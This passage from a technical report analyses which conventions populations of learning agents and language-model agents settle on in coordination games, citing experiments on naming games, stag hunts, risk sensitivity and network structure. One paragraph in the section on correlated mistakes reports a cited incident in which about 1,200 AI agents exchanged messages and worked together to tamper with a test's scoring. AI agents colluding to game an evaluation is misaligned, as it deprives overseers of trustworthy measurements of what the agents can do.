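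When the agents could condition their choice on the last two rounds, they played each action about half the time and learned equal values for both. This may be because stag and hare are both worth 1.5 against a partner who plays each half the time. Waldner and colleagues programmed their agents to choose almost at random when two values differ by less than 0.1, so two agents that randomise would tend to keep doing so. In the running game, B would be worth 0.5 more than the other action against such a partner, and the agents would soon stop randomising.

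The paper also includes simulated humans, some of which don't learn. The non-learners work out a partner's best reply to each of their own actions, then choose the action that gives them the highest payoff given that reply. In the stag hunt they always choose stag, and the learners paired with them chose it too. In the running game the same reasoning leads to A, because it gives a payoff of 4 rather than 2. A fixed partner can determine a learner's convention when the two play only each other. In a workshop of ten, one such agent would be one of each colleague's nine partners, too few to bring the others over the threshold.

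### The dynamic stag hunt and risk aversion

Gonzales and colleagues turned the stag hunt into a longer task. Two agents move around a nine-by-nine grid, collect resources and then meet to receive the payoffs in the table. More risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a combined return near 20, while less risk-averse agents settled on stag, with a return near 60. Agents trained without risk aversion also reached stag, but their returns fell between these two figures.

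Risk aversion breaks the tie in a way that can be calculated for a single meeting. One of the measures in the paper replaces the average payoff with

−(1/t) × ln(average of e^(−t × payoff)),

where a higher t puts more weight on bad outcomes. Hare pays 2 whatever the partner does, so its value stays at 2. Against a partner who tosses a coin, stag is worth 2 to a risk-neutral agent but only about 1.13 when t is 0.5. The share of stag players needed to make stag worthwhile becomes

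1 / (1 + e^(−2t)),

which is one half at t = 0 and 0.73 at t = 0.5. Any risk aversion thus makes the basin of hare larger than the basin of stag.

In the running game, the same degree of risk aversion raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.88. Two value learners playing A would then abandon it if they explored more than about 24% of the time, down from 67%. Greater caution may protect each agent from a bad partner, but it also makes the agents abandon the efficient convention more easily.

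The size of the effect in the experiment is harder to interpret. In Gonzales and colleagues' formula, a higher risk parameter means more risk aversion, but in their discussion of the experiments, a lower one does. The results above follow that discussion, in which agents with a parameter of at most 0.05 chose hare and those with at least 0.5 chose stag. The returns differ by a factor of three but the payoffs only by a factor of two, so the pairs on stag presumably met or matched more often.

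These agents also differ from the two value learners in the workshop. Their algorithm estimates the value of every combination of the two agents' actions. For each situation, it then computes an equilibrium in which the agents respond to risk-adjusted payoffs with some noise. All estimates start at their maximum, and combinations the agents have rarely tried receive a bonus. This optimism may have helped the less cautious agents discover the high payoff when both choose stag. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attitudes to risk can change which convention a training method produces, but weaker evidence about agents that learn separately from their own rewards.

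Gonzales and colleagues then tested the trained agents with partners that sometimes took a fixed action instead of the one they had learned. Pairs that had learned to hunt stag lost a large share of their return as these deviations became more common, while pairs that had learned to hunt hare lost little. The test measures how much mistakes reduce a convention's payoff, but it cannot show whether the agents would have switched conventions, because they had stopped learning.

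A second experiment shows why computing an equilibrium in every situation can cause problems. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they match on one action, a slightly different amount if they match on the other, and nothing otherwise. A solver that picks the better equilibrium switches from the first action to the second when the second payoff rises above 1. Learned payoffs always contain small errors, so agents may switch conventions from one situation to the next.

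Gonzales and colleagues suggest that this is why agents trained with a standard equilibrium solver did worse in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and must keep to a division of labour. Agents trained with noisy responses got higher returns, with or without risk aversion. When a partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the standard, risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept under 40%. Caution helped agents cope with mistakes in this game without much reducing their joint return, unlike in the stag hunt, where the cautious convention has a lower payoff.

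## Predicting the conventions of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can adopt a convention without any change to the model. Before each choice, a program writes the results of the agent's latest rounds into its prompt, the text the model reads before answering. This record changes from round to round, but the rule that turns it into a choice stays fixed. Such agents suit the theory better than reinforcement learners do, because researchers can measure the rule directly. A record of limited length has finitely many possible contents, so the population is a Markov process with finitely many states.

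### Measuring the choice rule

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the rule for a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both earn 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's record lists its own and its partners' choices in its last five rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible records of zero to five rounds.

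For each record, Flint and colleagues read off the scores that the model gives the two words and converted them into probabilities:

P(first word) = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. This is the formula for logit choice, with the scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of β. The gap between the two scores therefore plays the part of the payoff loss, and lowering the temperature makes mistakes rarer. A model that departs from a convention 1% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 0.01% of the time at 0.5, the setting Flint and colleagues used. But nothing ties the scores to the payoffs, so a model can depart from one word more readily than from another that pays the same.

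A computer can use the table of probabilities to simulate a population without calling the model again. It randomly picks a pair of agents, looks up their probabilities, samples their words and updates their records. Flint and colleagues compared such simulations with populations in which the model made every choice, and the results agreed closely.

For very large populations, they left out chance and followed the share of agents holding each record. Let x_k be the share with record k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. The shares stop changing when

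x_k = Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j), with the sum taken over all records i and j.

A resting point lasts only if small disturbances around it die out. Following the shares from different starting points gives the basins of attraction.

We can do the same for the running game on a small scale. Suppose a model's measured rule turned out to be a best reply to its last five partners' actions, with a mistake rate of ε. A is the best reply if at least four of the five played A, since three out of five is below the threshold of 2/3. When a share x of a large workshop plays A, the chance that an agent has met at least four A players is 5x⁴ − 4x⁵, so the resting points satisfy

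x = ε + (1 − 2ε)(5x⁴ − 4x⁵).

If agents remember five rounds and make no mistakes, A spreads only if more than about 87% of them already play it. At 80%, only 74% have met four or more A players in those rounds, so the share playing A falls. If agents remember ten rounds, the required share is about 73%. A short memory therefore makes A's basin much smaller than the payoffs alone suggest, and mistakes shrink it further. With a memory of five and a mistake rate of 2%, a large workshop that starts on A stays there, with about 97% playing A, but the convention collapses if the rate rises above about 3%.

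The resting points show where a large population goes, but not how it divides its time between conventions. To estimate that, one would start simulated groups in each convention and measure how long they take to leave it. Two agents who play only each other always hold mirror-image records, so a pair has 1,024 long-run states. Wicks and Greenwald's exact algorithm could probably handle that many, but larger groups have far too many states for it.

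Flint and colleagues' results show which convention a population reaches first, not the share of time it spends in each. Their runs ended once the agents agreed, or after 1,000 population rounds, each with as many pairings as there are agents. They treat full agreement as permanent, although the formula always leaves some chance of choosing the other word.

The method also depends on how the model answers. Flint and colleagues had the models state their choice before any reasons, to make the scores easy to find. If a model reasons at length before choosing, researchers have to estimate each probability from repeated trials. At a true mistake rate of 0.1%, a thousand trials would produce only about one mistake.

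### Names that pay the same

The naming-game experiments began with Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They paired 24 copies of a model at random and let each agent choose from ten letters, with the same payoffs and five-round memory. The prompt didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. All four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on a shared letter, and all but the oldest did so within 15 population rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

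Agents earn the same reward whichever letter they agree on, so if all mistakes were equally likely, a population would spend an equal share of its time on each letter. But in the experiments, populations settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, which individual agents preferred before their first round. Groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had no preference. When the only choices were Q and M, new agents picked each about half the time, but groups tended to settle on M.

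Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how the model reads its record. The next table gives some of their measurements for Llama 3.1. If the model treated the two letters alike, the two columns would be equal.

| Agent's record so far | Chance of choosing M, if x is M | Chance of choosing Q, if x is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on x once | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Matched on x twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Played the other letter and saw x, then matched on x | 100.0% | 99.6% |
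| Matched on x, then played x and saw the other letter | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Played x and saw the other letter, then the reverse | 84.8% | 45.1% |

The largest difference is in the last row, after two consecutive failures. By the third round, 56% of choices are M. Agents then meet M more often and have more success with it, so its lead grows.

The second row gives an early estimate of how often agents would depart from each convention. After two matches, Llama 3.1 departs from M about 0.1% of the time and from Q about 1.1%. Mistake rates thus differ between conventions, as in Bergin and Lipman's argument, but here the payoffs are equal and cannot explain the difference. After a single match, Llama 3.1 departs from M more often than from Q, so predicting how long each convention lasts would require the rates for full five-round records.

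Flint and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leanings between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Testing one agent with an empty record is therefore a poor way to predict a group's convention. All four models are fairly old, so newer models may not share their particular biases.

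### Chance in small groups, bias in large ones

Group size affects how predictable the winner is. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues found that "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. The size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two agents for one combination of model and words to about ten thousand for another. Size can also change which word the agents favour. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settle on "gay".

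In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) uses a simple model to explain the role of chance. Each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker draws one label from its probabilities and says it, and a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. If speakers could pass on all their probabilities, agents who start out evenly split would stay that way. Because speakers say only one label, an arbitrary early choice becomes evidence for the next agent and can eventually lead to agreement.

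One message changes only one of the N listeners, so chance moves a large population slowly. In Tanaka's model, agreement by chance alone takes on the order of N/α² population rounds. A slight shared bias pushes every listener in the same direction, so in a large enough group it decides the outcome before chance has much effect. When GPT-4o agents named an object "Dog" or "Cat", groups of 8 settled on different names in different runs, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

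Temperature also affects this balance. In Tanaka's model, a temperature below 1 exaggerates any leaning an agent has, which strengthens the systematic push relative to chance. Flint and colleagues report that their main findings held at the temperatures they tried.

A convention can win predictably in a large group without being stochastically stable. Flint and colleagues found that both conventions are stable resting points for many combinations of model and words. In these cases the same word wins every time because all the populations start with empty records, and that starting point lies in the word's basin of attraction. A large population that started on the other word could stay there for a very long time. For other combinations, the less favoured word is not a stable resting point, so small departures from it grow and the starting point matters little.

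### Memory and who meets whom

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied how much agents remember. They placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each had three neighbours, and let them choose from ten letters for 1,600 pairings. On networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two rounds matched 99.6% of the time by the end, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten, because the longer records still included choices that others had already abandoned.

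In networks with tighter clusters, a longer memory made groups settle sooner, after about 190 pairings with a memory of ten, compared with 926 with a memory of two. But they settled into several local conventions instead of a common one. In the workshop calculation above, a longer memory widened A's basin because it gave agents a more accurate picture of the population. In these experiments, a longer memory also had a disadvantage, because that picture went out of date.

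Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that a rule of best replying to partners' past choices fitted the agents' choices better than a rule of repeating whatever had worked before. The best-reply rule is close to Young's adaptive play, so the finding supports counting mistakes to predict such agents' conventions, at least as a first approximation.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, applied the measured rules of the four models to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the models, agreement came fastest when any agent could meet any other and slowest when each agent had only four partners, which took up to about twelve times as long. With 16 partners each, QwQ agents took at most 1.8 times as long as when any agent could meet any other.

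Having few neighbours made change much faster in the ring of technicians, but that result is about how quickly a few mistakes upset an established convention. These agents start without one, and neighbourhoods that agree on different words early on delay agreement across the population. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the agents' partners before every interaction, the agents usually agreed sooner.

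The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations where every run reached agreement, the same word won most runs on all the networks. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when anyone could meet anyone, but lost every run when each agent had four partners. The network can also determine whether agents agree at all. Large Llama populations never settled on either "young" or "old" when anyone could meet anyone, but always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners. When the partners were reshuffled, the agents again failed to agree.

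### Leaving an established name

Predictions from stochastic stability depend on how many departures it takes to overturn a convention, and these experiments provide some evidence about that number. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement and added committed agents, who always chose the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to make the others switch ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

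In a large population of unbiased agents who follow the majority of their last five partners' choices, committed agents would overturn a convention once they made up about 17% of the population, by a calculation like the one for the workshop. In Passaro and colleagues' well-mixed populations, GPT-4o agents come closest to this figure, with a median of 17% for overturning the favoured word and 10% for overturning the other. For QwQ agents, the medians are 44% and 23%.

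These percentages show that the two conventions usually differ in strength, but they don't measure resistance, because committed agents never switch back, whereas a mistake lasts one round. On the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median share needed to tip the population was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. For most models, populations on networks were also easier to tip than well-mixed ones, which agrees better with the ring result.

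Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 populations abandon the weaker letter, and Passaro and colleagues saw other populations abandon "short" for "tall" and, on networks, "her" for "his". The agents' own deviations caused these shifts, but the shifts went in only one direction and were between options with equal payoffs.

### Stag hunts with unequal payoffs

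In two recent studies, language-model agents choose between conventions with different payoffs. Stag is the efficient action and hare the safe one in both, but the theory predicts opposite outcomes because the studies require different numbers of stag hunters.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in groups of up to five. In the setting they examine most closely, stag pays 4 if at least three of the five choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 2. Let q be the chance that each of the other four agents chooses stag. Stag is the better choice if at least two of them do so with a probability of at least one half:

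1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ ≥ 1/2, which means q ≥ 0.39.

Stag thus has the larger basin. Against four agents who choose by coin toss, stag earns 2.75 on average and hare earns 2. Hare is only the more cautious choice in this setting, although Liu and colleagues call universal hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. If agents revise one at a time, two mistakes can move the group from hare to stag, but it takes three to move it from stag to hare. The theory therefore predicts frequent stag play.

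The models often chose stag, but the experiment is a weak test. In every five-agent run, the program reversed the actions of at least one agent before the others saw them. Before the reversals, at least three agents chose stag in 97% of rounds with one such agent and in 78% with four. With four, the hunt succeeded in only 12% of rounds after the reversals. The prompt also asked agents to help the group reach "the best equilibrium", which could explain a preference for stag without any learning. The agents moved in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, and each run lasted at most four rounds.

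The study is more useful as evidence about how models respond to others. Liu and colleagues compared about 2,850 choices with rules under which a player chooses stag when enough others have announced it. These rules matched 83–85% of the choices overall. The best rule matched 96% of GPT-5.2's choices, but none matched more than 62% of a small Llama model's. Best reply is therefore a good starting assumption for some models but a poor one for others.

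In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) made stag much harder to sustain. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5, a small model with seven billion parameters, played for 20 rounds. Stag paid 20 if all ten chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always paid 12. Stag is the better choice only if each of the other nine chooses it with a probability above 94%, because 0.94⁹ is just under 0.6 (12/20).

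Hare is the stochastically stable convention because it is much harder to leave than stag. If one agent chooses hare by mistake, hare becomes the best reply for the other nine, whereas nine agents must choose stag by mistake before the tenth has a reason to join them. If all ten best-reply to the previous round at once, leaving hare takes ten simultaneous mistakes, because after only nine, each of the nine has seen one other agent choose hare and goes back to it. With a mistake rate of 1%, such agents would keep stag for about 10 rounds on average and hare for about 10²⁰.

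The groups nevertheless hunted stag most of the time. Ilami and Heydari add up all ten agents' payoffs, giving later rounds slightly less weight. On this measure, a group that always succeeded at stag would earn 2,566, and one that always chose hare would earn 1,540. The groups averaged 2,082 when agents saw only the overall result of the previous round, and 2,408 when they could also see every other agent's past choices. A round without a successful hunt yields at most the payoff when everyone chooses hare. With rounds weighted the same way, the hunt must therefore have succeeded in at least 53% of rounds in the first case and 85% in the second. However, the differences across all the levels of information they tried were not statistically significant.

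This doesn't contradict the prediction, because 20 rounds are too few to measure the long-run share of time spent in each convention. At a mistake rate of 1%, a group has a 13% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a mistaken hare, and that chance reaches 50% only if the rate falls to about 0.35%. So either these agents made very few mistakes or they often returned to stag after a failed hunt instead of best-replying to it. Counting how many switched after the first failure would help distinguish the two explanations. The prompt may also have contributed, since it stated that coordinating on stag earns everyone far more than hare.

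None of these studies has run long enough to observe a population switching back and forth between conventions with unequal payoffs. The stag hunts lasted at most 20 rounds, and the longer naming games use words with equal payoffs and end once the agents agree. These experiments therefore don't test stochastic stability in its usual sense. Measuring how long a population takes to leave each convention, as suggested for the berry-planting agents, would work here too in a game like the workshop's.

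### When copies of a model err together

The long waiting times calculated earlier depend on mistakes being independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The next table shows how much independence matters in the workshop of ten, where leaving A takes three mistakes and leaving B takes eight. In every row, each technician errs in 1% of periods on average.

| How the mistakes occur | Average stay in A (periods) | Average stay in B (periods) |
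|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8,800 | 226 trillion |
| In one period out of 50, each technician errs with probability one half; otherwise nobody errs | 53 | 914 |
| In one period out of 100, all ten err together | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, B still lasts longer, but only by a factor of 17 instead of 26 billion. In the third row, the difference disappears. As with the logging failure discussed earlier, the number of mistakes a convention can withstand no longer matters, so the share of time spent in each convention depends only on how often such joint mistakes happen in each.

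None of the studies here measured whether agents' mistakes coincide, so we can only infer how closely real agents resemble these rows. Separate copies of a model normally draw their answers separately, so sharing a model doesn't by itself make them err in the same round. But they do share the same probability of a mistake. If something in every agent's prompt changes at once, such as an instruction or a faulty report, that probability may rise for all of them, as in the second row. The large simulations by Flint and colleagues and by Passaro and colleagues can't show this, because they draw each agent's choice separately from a fixed table.

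Mehdizadeh and Hilbert provide indirect evidence that different companies' models behave similarly. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini 240 records from their Gemini runs, and the two models made the same choice as Gemini in 95% and 94% of cases. But agreement on the sensible choice in ordinary records doesn't show that the models also make the same mistakes.

Agents that can exchange messages may also deviate together because they can coordinate. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test. Like strikers, such agents can depart from an expected pattern in large numbers far sooner than they would through independent mistakes.

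A model update can change every agent's rule at once. No study here replaced the model in the middle of a run, so the likely effects are again inferred. If the agents keep their records, the convention will probably survive at first, because different models tend to respond to the same record in the same way. But it may not be a stable resting point under the new rule, just as "short" was not one for Llama agents. If the update also erases the records, the population starts again, and the new model's biases may lead it to a different convention.

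Updates therefore limit how long a convention can last, however many mistakes it would take to overturn it. If an update arrives every 26 weeks and one in four leads to a switch, a convention lasts no more than about two years on average. For a population with rare independent mistakes, this limit would matter far more than a calculation that the convention will last trillions of periods.

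## Making the efficient convention the stable one

A designer who wants everyone in the workshop to write logs can change the payoffs, the agents' attitude to risk, their learning rule, or whom they meet and what they can signal beforehand. Each of these changes can make A the stochastically stable convention. But a workshop that starts on B may take centuries to leave it, so we also need to know how long the switch to A takes.

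### Changing the payoffs

Suppose the owner pays a technician g whenever she writes a log and receives none. The threshold becomes

(2 − g) / (3 − g),

which is below one half when g is greater than 1. Alternatively, the owner can reduce what a B player earns against an A player from 3 to some lower amount c, for example by making logs harder to use for people who don't write their own. Like the fines on B players discussed earlier, this lowers the threshold, which is below one half when c is less than 2. Either change has to exceed 1 in a large workshop, and the owner can also combine smaller amounts of both. In the workshop of ten, the total has to exceed 1.4, because nobody is her own partner.

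The two changes have different effects on a workshop that already follows B. Lowering c doesn't help a technician who writes logs alone, because she still earns nothing when all her partners play B. Even at c = 0, forty technicians with a mistake rate of 0.1 take about 54,000 periods on average to leave B. A guarantee of 1.5 also makes A stable, but the same workshop would stay in B for about 290,000 periods. Once the guarantee exceeds 2, though, A is the better choice whatever the others do, so B is no longer a convention and everyone switches at the first opportunity.

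The guarantee is expensive only during the change, when up to a quarter of the technicians may be playing A with a partner who plays B. After that, a guarantee of 2.5 costs about 0.23 per technician per period at a mistake rate of 0.1, while A pays 2 more than B. If the owner withdraws the guarantee, the threshold returns to 2/3. The workshop of forty would then keep A for 11,300 periods on average, but the workshop of ten would lose A after about 14, so a small workshop needs the guarantee permanently.

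The owner also has to be able to check who went without a log, since otherwise technicians can collect the guarantee by hiding the logs they receive. The guarantee g should be at most 5. A mismatched pair earns 3 + g in total and a pair on A earns 8, so above that limit partners can gain by mismatching on purpose and sharing the money.

### Changing attitudes to risk

If the payoffs are fixed, a designer may still be able to change how agents evaluate them, especially if the agents are software. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with the entropic risk measure,

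(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θ × payoff)).

This is one of the measures Gonzales and colleagues use in their dynamic stag hunt, but with the sign of its parameter reversed. Here θ is positive for risk-seeking agents, negative for risk-averse agents, and zero for agents who use the ordinary average.

For small θ, the measure is roughly the average payoff plus θ/2 times the variance. Against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, A yields 4 or 0, with a variance of 4, and B yields 3 or 2, with a variance of 0.25. Risk-seeking agents therefore value A above its average of 2, and B only slightly above its average of 2.5.

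To find the exact point at which A overtakes B, write y for e^θ. A is worth more against the coin-tosser when

y⁴ + 1 > y³ + y².

For positive θ, this simplifies to y³ > y + 1, which holds when y is above 1.325, that is, when θ is above about 0.28. If all mistakes are equally likely, A is the stable convention above this cutoff in a large enough workshop. The closer θ is to the cutoff, the larger the workshop has to be. Under logit choice, where the payoff losses along the whole path matter, the cutoff is about 0.42. When θ is between the two cutoffs, the prediction depends on how the agents err.

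Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists in every symmetric two-action game where one convention gives the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case. For games with more actions, they show that when mistakes are equally likely, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select a convention that is efficient in a stricter sense, if one exists.

Their threshold formula also shows how well a payoff change works if the agents are more cautious than the designer expected. The next table gives the payoff changes that make A stable in a large workshop where all mistakes are equally likely.

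| Payoff to change | Now | Needed at θ = 0 | Needed at θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | above 1 | above 1.57 |
| B against A | 3 | below 2 | below 0.53 |
| A against A | 4 | above 5 | no amount is enough |

Cautious agents respond best to protection against the bad outcome. Raising the reward for success doesn't work at θ = −0.5, because such agents give very little weight to increases in the highest payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues also give a condition that makes A stable at every θ, under both logit choice and equally likely mistakes. Matching on A must yield at least as much as matching on B, an A player who meets a B player must earn at least as much as that B player, and at least one of these inequalities must be strict. To meet this condition in the running game, the owner would have to close the whole gap of 3 between the mismatch payoffs. Making the two systems incompatible,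 as in the second table of this report, does so.

Making agents risk-seeking leads them to take bad gambles outside the game. At θ = 0.3, an agent would turn down a guaranteed payoff of 2.5 for a coin toss between 4 and 0, which is worth only 2 on average. A designer would therefore want to limit the change to decisions about coordination.

### Changing only some of the agents

A designer may control only part of a population. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies this case with the running game's payoffs and equally likely mistakes. In one example, 30 of 100 agents are strongly risk-seeking (θ = 2) and the other 70 are risk-averse (θ = −0.5). The risk-seekers choose A once 2% of the population does, while the risk-averse agents choose it only once 88% does. The population can therefore settle in a split state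 where the risk-seekers play A and the rest play B.

This split state is stochastically stable. It takes 3 mistakes to reach it from B and 13 from A, but 28 to return to B and 58 to move on to A. The average payoff is

4 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7² = 1.97,

which is slightly less than the 2 that everyone earns in the B convention. All the agents have the same payoff table and would prefer A, so the failure is due only to their different attitudes to risk.

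Suppose that all 100 agents are risk-neutral and a designer raises θ to 2 for n of them. The unchanged agents choose A once 67 agents play it. Moving from the split state to A therefore takes 67 − n mistakes, and moving back takes 34. A is stable only if moving to it takes fewer mistakes than moving back, so n must be at least 34. Making the changed agents more risk-seeking doesn't reduce this minimum, because they already play A in the split state. Changing more agents can't make up for too small an increase in θ, because if θ stays below 0.28, the changed agents still need more than half the population on A before they choose it.

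Changing too few agents can leave the population worse off than changing none. If the designer changes between 6 and 32 agents, the split state is the only stable one, and the average payoff is below 2. The payoff is lowest, at about 1.92, when a sixth of the agents are risk-seeking. If the designer adds new risk-seekers instead of changing existing agents, they need 51 people rather than 34, because the original 100 all keep their threshold.

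Mohammadi and colleagues do not estimate how long the change takes, and in this example changing only 34 agents would take too long to be useful. Suppose everyone revises at once with a mistake rate of 0.1. After the designer changes 34 agents, the population leaves B for the split state almost immediately. It then stays there until about half of the 66 unchanged agents choose A by mistake in the same period, which takes about 10¹⁷ periods on average. The designer should therefore change at least 67 agents, which is enough to bring the rest over the threshold without simultaneous mistakes.

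### Changing the learning rule

Perturbed learning automata, the simple reinforcement learners described earlier, favour B in the running game. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) modifies them so that two partners favour A. Each agent keeps an aspiration level, a slow running average of its own rewards. When an action earns a reward u at or above this level, the agent moves the action's probability a fraction s × u of the way to one, as before. When the reward is below the level, the fraction is smaller, and if the shortfall is large enough, it is only s × h, where h is a small constant.

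As before, we add 1 to every payoff so that all are positive. An agent that tries A in the B convention earns 1 instead of 3, and one that tries B in the A convention earns 4 instead of 5. With a strong enough penalty for disappointment, both experiments have almost no effect on the agent's habits, so B loses the advantage it had from its larger deviation loss. The outcome then depends on which player switches after a mismatch. If the B player switches to A, it earns 5, and if the A player switches to B, it earns 3. In Chasparis's analysis, a switch with a higher reward is more likely to last, so A is stable whichever convention is risk-dominant.

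This analysis uses the same estimate as Chasparis's earlier work. That estimate greatly understates how often agents switch to a better reply, so the simulations are important evidence. In a stag hunt where B is risk-dominant, the share of rounds in which both agents chose A approached one as the runs became longer, but stayed small under the original rule.

Simultaneous experiments probably contribute to this result. At the simulated settings, two partners on B both try A by chance about once in 2,500 rounds. Each then earns more than it is used to, and its probability of choosing A rises from almost zero to about 0.3. If two partners on A both try B, each earns less than it is used to, and its probability of choosing B rises to only about 0.002.

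The result does not extend automatically to larger groups. In the workshop of ten, moving from B to A would disappoint six technicians in a row, but moving from A to B would disappoint only three. If each disappointing move is about equally unlikely, B is stable again. For larger games, Chasparis proves that under certain conditions the stable states are Nash equilibria, but they need not be efficient.

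The rule requires an agent to observe only its own actions and rewards, but it can be slow. Smaller learning steps make the agents more consistent in the long run but slow the process further, and Chasparis says the delay may be prohibitive in engineering. One remedy is to start with large steps and reduce them later.

Other rules use moods instead of probabilities, and *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) reviews several. Young's trial-and-error learning leads to Nash equilibria in a broad class of games, and Bary Pradelski and Young later adapted it to favour efficient ones. Another rule, by Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao, is designed to reach the highest total payoff.

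A simplified rule of this type shows how moods can favour A. A discontented agent picks an action at random. It then settles on that action with a probability that depends on what it has just earned:

0.01^((4 − payoff)/4).

A searching agent always settles after a payoff of 4, and settles 32% of the time after 3, 10% after 2 and 1% after 0. A settled agent repeats its action until its payoff changes, then applies the same test to the new payoff. It also experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. One experiment usually unsettles a pair in either convention, but most searches end on A because both agents accept a payoff of 4 immediately. By my calculation for these settings, the pair spends about 93% of its time on A, and a pair on B leaves it after about 5,000 rounds on average.

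The search becomes much harder in larger groups. If ten discontented agents pick at random, they all choose A once in 1,024 rounds on average. For forty agents, this happens about once in a trillion rounds. Noisy payoffs cause another problem, because a settled agent may mistake noise for a change in its partner's behaviour. The only earlier rule in Chasparis's review that deals with noise requires all agents to hold their actions fixed during synchronised phases, so they must already have a way to coordinate the timing of those phases.

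### Changing whom agents meet and what they can signal

A few A players can do well if they mostly meet one another. Suppose the workshop has two rooms, technicians work only with people in their own room, and anyone can move and choose a new action at the same time. If everyone is in one room playing B, two technicians who move to the empty room and play A earn 4 each. The others then do best by joining them and playing A. Two deviations are therefore enough to end the B convention in a workshop of any size, while ending the A convention takes deviations by about a third of the technicians.

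This works only if newcomers change their habits when they arrive. If a technician who still plays B joins the first two, each of those two has one partner on A and one on B. Half is below the threshold of 2/3, so they stop writing logs. The A players therefore need to be able to turn such people away, at least until their group is larger. The new room must also have enough space, or those left behind will keep playing B.

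An alternative is to let people follow both conventions. Sandholm describes a model, adapted from work by Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen, in which people can pay a fixed cost to match whatever their partner does. Two people who both pay it use the efficient action with each other. Suppose a technician in the ring has one neighbour on A and one on B. She earns an average of 2 with A, 2.5 with B, and 3 minus the cost if she pays to use both. Paying is her best choice if the cost is below 0.5.

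Flexible technicians make A spread. Once both of a flexible technician's neighbours play A or are flexible, she can switch to A and save the cost of flexibility. When flexibility is cheap, A becomes the stable convention, although B would be stable in the same ring without the flexible option. Sandholm notes that A is also selected when everyone meets everyone, but reaching it then takes extremely long. The designer therefore needs both a cheap flexible option and a network in which people have few neighbours.

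Communication can also bring A players together, although promises alone don't prove what a player will do, as Aumann's objection showed. In the evolutionary models that Sandholm reviews, messages have no meaning at first and acquire one through use. Before each match, each player sends one of two messages and can make her action depend on the message she receives.

Suppose everyone plays B and ignores the messages. People have no reason to prefer either message, so their choices drift. If one message falls out of use, a technician can start sending it and write a log only for partners who send it too. She loses nothing while she is the only sender, because she still plays B with everyone else. When a second technician does the same, the two recognise each other and earn 4 together. Others gain by joining them, until the whole workshop plays A. In this model, where people never switch to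 a strategy with a lower payoff, the workshop then keeps playing A.

A message must first fall out of use, which can take too long. If one technician at a time changes her message, it takes about 580 changes on average in a workshop of ten. For forty people, Sandholm gives a wait of about thirty trillion periods. A direct calculation for the same process gives about half a trillion, which is still too long to be practical.

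A designer can avoid this wait by introducing a message that nobody has used before. But people who always play B may start sending it too. The game among senders is the same as before, so playing A is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the other senders play it. A new message therefore has the same weakness as a new room, and it works best if the first users can keep it to themselves until enough of them play A.

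### Losses when partners fail

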